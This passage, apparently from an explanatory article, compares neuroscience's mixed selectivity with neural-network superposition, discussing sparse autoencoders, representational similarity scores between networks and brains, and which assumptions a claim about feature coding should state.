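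Language models show the same tendency. Shi and colleagues explain that one latent for a conjunction uses fewer active latents than two latents for its parts, so a specific latent can replace a general one in some contexts. Changing the dictionary's design can reduce the problem. In an experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B, researchers required small portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activity on their own. For latents that represent a word's first letter, this lowered a measure of such replacement from 0.49 to 0.05, though the dictionary explained slightly less of the activity.

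Even perfect recovery of S and C could miss the quantity that matters. The mouse that compares a smell with a fruit needs to know whether S equals C, and a readout that receives only S and C faces the XOR problem again. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that need a function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves. Shi and colleagues note that this is an interpretation, not a derived result. They add that Orhan and Ma's analysis gives every variable a value on every trial and leaves out decoders with a threshold, whereas the toy models of superposition rely on sparse features and a threshold to suppress interference.

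### Dimensionality and the number of features

Dimensionality does not measure how many features a population stores, though the mixed selectivity account's emphasis on high dimensionality can suggest that it does. A population with a neuron for each combination of three two-valued variables shows seven dimensions but stores only three features. A population of 20 linear neurons that stores 100 rare features shows only two dimensions if the experimenter varies two of those features.

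Feature counts are an equally poor guide to what a readout can compute. No linear readout of the second population can compute the XOR of those two features, whereas a linear readout of the first can compute the XOR of any two of its variables.

The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't measure the number of features. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were in use. The researchers who released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, warned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features, because many probably overlap. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good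 score therefore doesn't show that the latents are the model's own features.

### Methods that only undo a rotation

Some methods can separate the features in polysemantic activity without having to deal with superposition. For example, when two neurons carry two independent features rotated by 45 degrees, independent component analysis can undo the rotation under standard conditions by looking for directions whose values are statistically independent.

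With a third feature, the three directions can be arranged 120 degrees apart, so that they add up to zero. A linear method that seems to recover f₁ and f₂ as its two components then actually returns f₁ − f₃ and f₂ − f₃. These equal f₁ and f₂ whenever the third feature is absent, so the method would pass a test that varies only the first two. When only the third feature is present, the method returns −1 for both of the others.

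Shi and colleagues point out that principal-component, factor and conventional independent-component analyses return at most as many directions as there are neurons. Better tuning can't remove this limit. Machine-learning research on disentangled representations, which tries to give each underlying variable its own unit, also usually assumes fewer variables than dimensions. Such methods may work well on a recording with a handful of task variables, but that isn't evidence that they would work on a layer that stores thousands of rare features.

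The theorem in the first step of Klindt and colleagues' framework has the same limit, so a reader who knows only its conclusion could mistake it for a proof that features in superposition are recoverable.

To show that a method handles superposition, researchers need to test it on known features that outnumber the dimensions. Sparse autoencoders can return more directions than there are neurons, but these may not be the right ones. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that standard sparse autoencoders fall short of the best possible recovery because their encoder, a single linear map followed by a ReLU, is too simple to solve the sparse optimisation problem. Encoders with an extra layer recovered the features better.

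### Similarity between networks with the same features

Researchers often compare a brain area with an artificial network by presenting the same inputs to both and scoring how alike their activity is. For each system, representational similarity analysis tabulates how similar the responses to every pair of inputs are, then correlates the two tables. Centred kernel alignment compares such tables in a similar way, and linear regression predicts one system's activity from the other's. Liu and colleagues asked what these scores measure when both systems are in superposition.

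They model the activity as y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features and A maps them onto m neurons, with m smaller than n. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, then with many inputs the first two scores both approach

Tr(G₁G₂) / √(Tr(G₁²) × Tr(G₂²))

where G = AᵀA is a system's table of overlaps between feature directions, and Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. The score is high only if the two systems overlap their features in the same way.

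Two networks that represent the same features can get a lower similarity score than two that share fewer features. In one pair of small networks, each stores features 1 to 4 in two neurons. One network stores 1 opposite 2 and 3 opposite 4, and the other stores 1 opposite 3 and 2 opposite 4. Their score is 4/8, or 0.5. In a second pair, each network has four neurons and no superposition. One represents features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other represents 1, 2, 3 and 5. They share only three features, but their score is 3/4, or 0.75. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations when the pair with identical features was more heavily compressed.

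If two systems with m neurons each represent the same n features, and choose their directions at random and independently, the expected score is about m/(m + n). For 1,000 shared features and 100 neurons, this is only 0.09. With 1,000 neurons, every feature could have its own, but the expected score is still about 0.5 because random directions overlap anyway. The score therefore falls whenever the two systems' overlaps are unrelated, and some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than neurons.

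Liu and colleagues then compared recovered features instead of raw activity. They trained pairs of networks to compress known features and recover them. As compression increased, the score for raw activity fell, but the features recovered from one network still predicted the other's activity almost perfectly, as long as the layer was wide enough for sparse recovery. Autoencoders trained without access to the true features came close to this result.

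They also tested two pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's sparse code predicted the other's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. This is weaker evidence of superposition because the code had twice as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and it was also trained to reconstruct the other model's activity. Either of these could raise the score in models without superposition.

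#### What follows for brains and models

These results affect how to interpret a comparison between a brain area and a model only if the area uses superposition and arranges its features differently from the model. In that case, the two can share features and still get a low similarity score, and a ranking of models by their similarity to the brain may partly reflect how little each model compresses its features. If the area doesn't use superposition, a low score is better evidence that they represent different things.

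Liu and colleagues treated both conditions as assumptions and tested their results only on artificial networks. They also give a reason for doubt. Some visual cells, including cells selective for faces, have strikingly similar tuning across individuals and species, so prominent features may have dedicated neurons. Recording only some of an area's cells could also lower the score, because a small sample compresses the features even if the whole area doesn't.

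Nonlinear mixing lowers the score for another reason. Let S and C each be −1 or 1, equally often. One population has two neurons, which respond as S and C. A second population has those two and a third that responds as S×C. The formula, with S×C counted as a third feature, gives a score of 0.82. The shortfall reflects a real difference, since a linear readout can compute the XOR of S and C only from the second population. A researcher who treated all mixing as superposition might dismiss this difference as an effect of how the features are packed.

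### Where one label is enough

The distinction doesn't matter for describing what a single neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to dog noses and metal poles, that description is true whatever the cause, and either field's term will do. Both accounts also imply that researchers should study directions in the activity of whole populations as well as single neurons.

Using one label does little harm for layers that compute conjunctions of sparse features, such as the layer that detects pairs among 100 features. Black and colleagues make a similar point in interpretability research. A ReLU network divides activity space into regions called polytopes, and within each region it acts as a single linear map plus a constant. Scaling up an image's activity can push it across a boundary and change its meaning for later layers. In one example, this made an image model classify a cougar as a cheetah.

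Black and colleagues infer that if every combination of features interacts differently with the nonlinearities, every combination behaves like a different feature. A neuroscientist would say that the neurons in such a layer have nonlinear mixed selectivity. Whether we call this mixed selectivity or superposition matters only if nothing downstream uses the combinations.

### What a claim should state

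Shi and colleagues argue that a comparison between mixed selectivity and superposition should specify the feature statistics, the permitted readout and the target computation. The most important feature statistic is how often the variables occur together, because it determines how much harm sharing a neuron does. The readout matters because two rare features in one neuron are recoverable with a ReLU but not with a linear decoder. The target computation determines whether the network needs the separate variables or their conjunction. The comparison also needs to state which variables the analyst chose and how wide the layer is. A neuron that responds to spoken and written praise is mixed or pure depending on the choice of variables, and superposition is a claim about the number of features per dimension.

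The table gives these facts for the monkey recordings and for the three neurons that detect "social security" in a Pythia language model.

| Fact | Monkey prefrontal cells | "Social security" neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen variables | First object, second object and task | Pairs of adjacent tokens |
| Co-occurrence | All three variables have a value on every trial | Only one pair can end at each position in the text |
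| Permitted readout | A weighted sum with a threshold, fitted by the experimenters | The sum of three neurons' activity, with a threshold |
| Width | 237 recorded cells, with more added by relabelling the objects; the full population is larger | Thousands of neurons in the layer, all of them measurable |
| Target computation | Any two-way grouping of the 24 conditions | Telling one phrase from all other observed token combinations |
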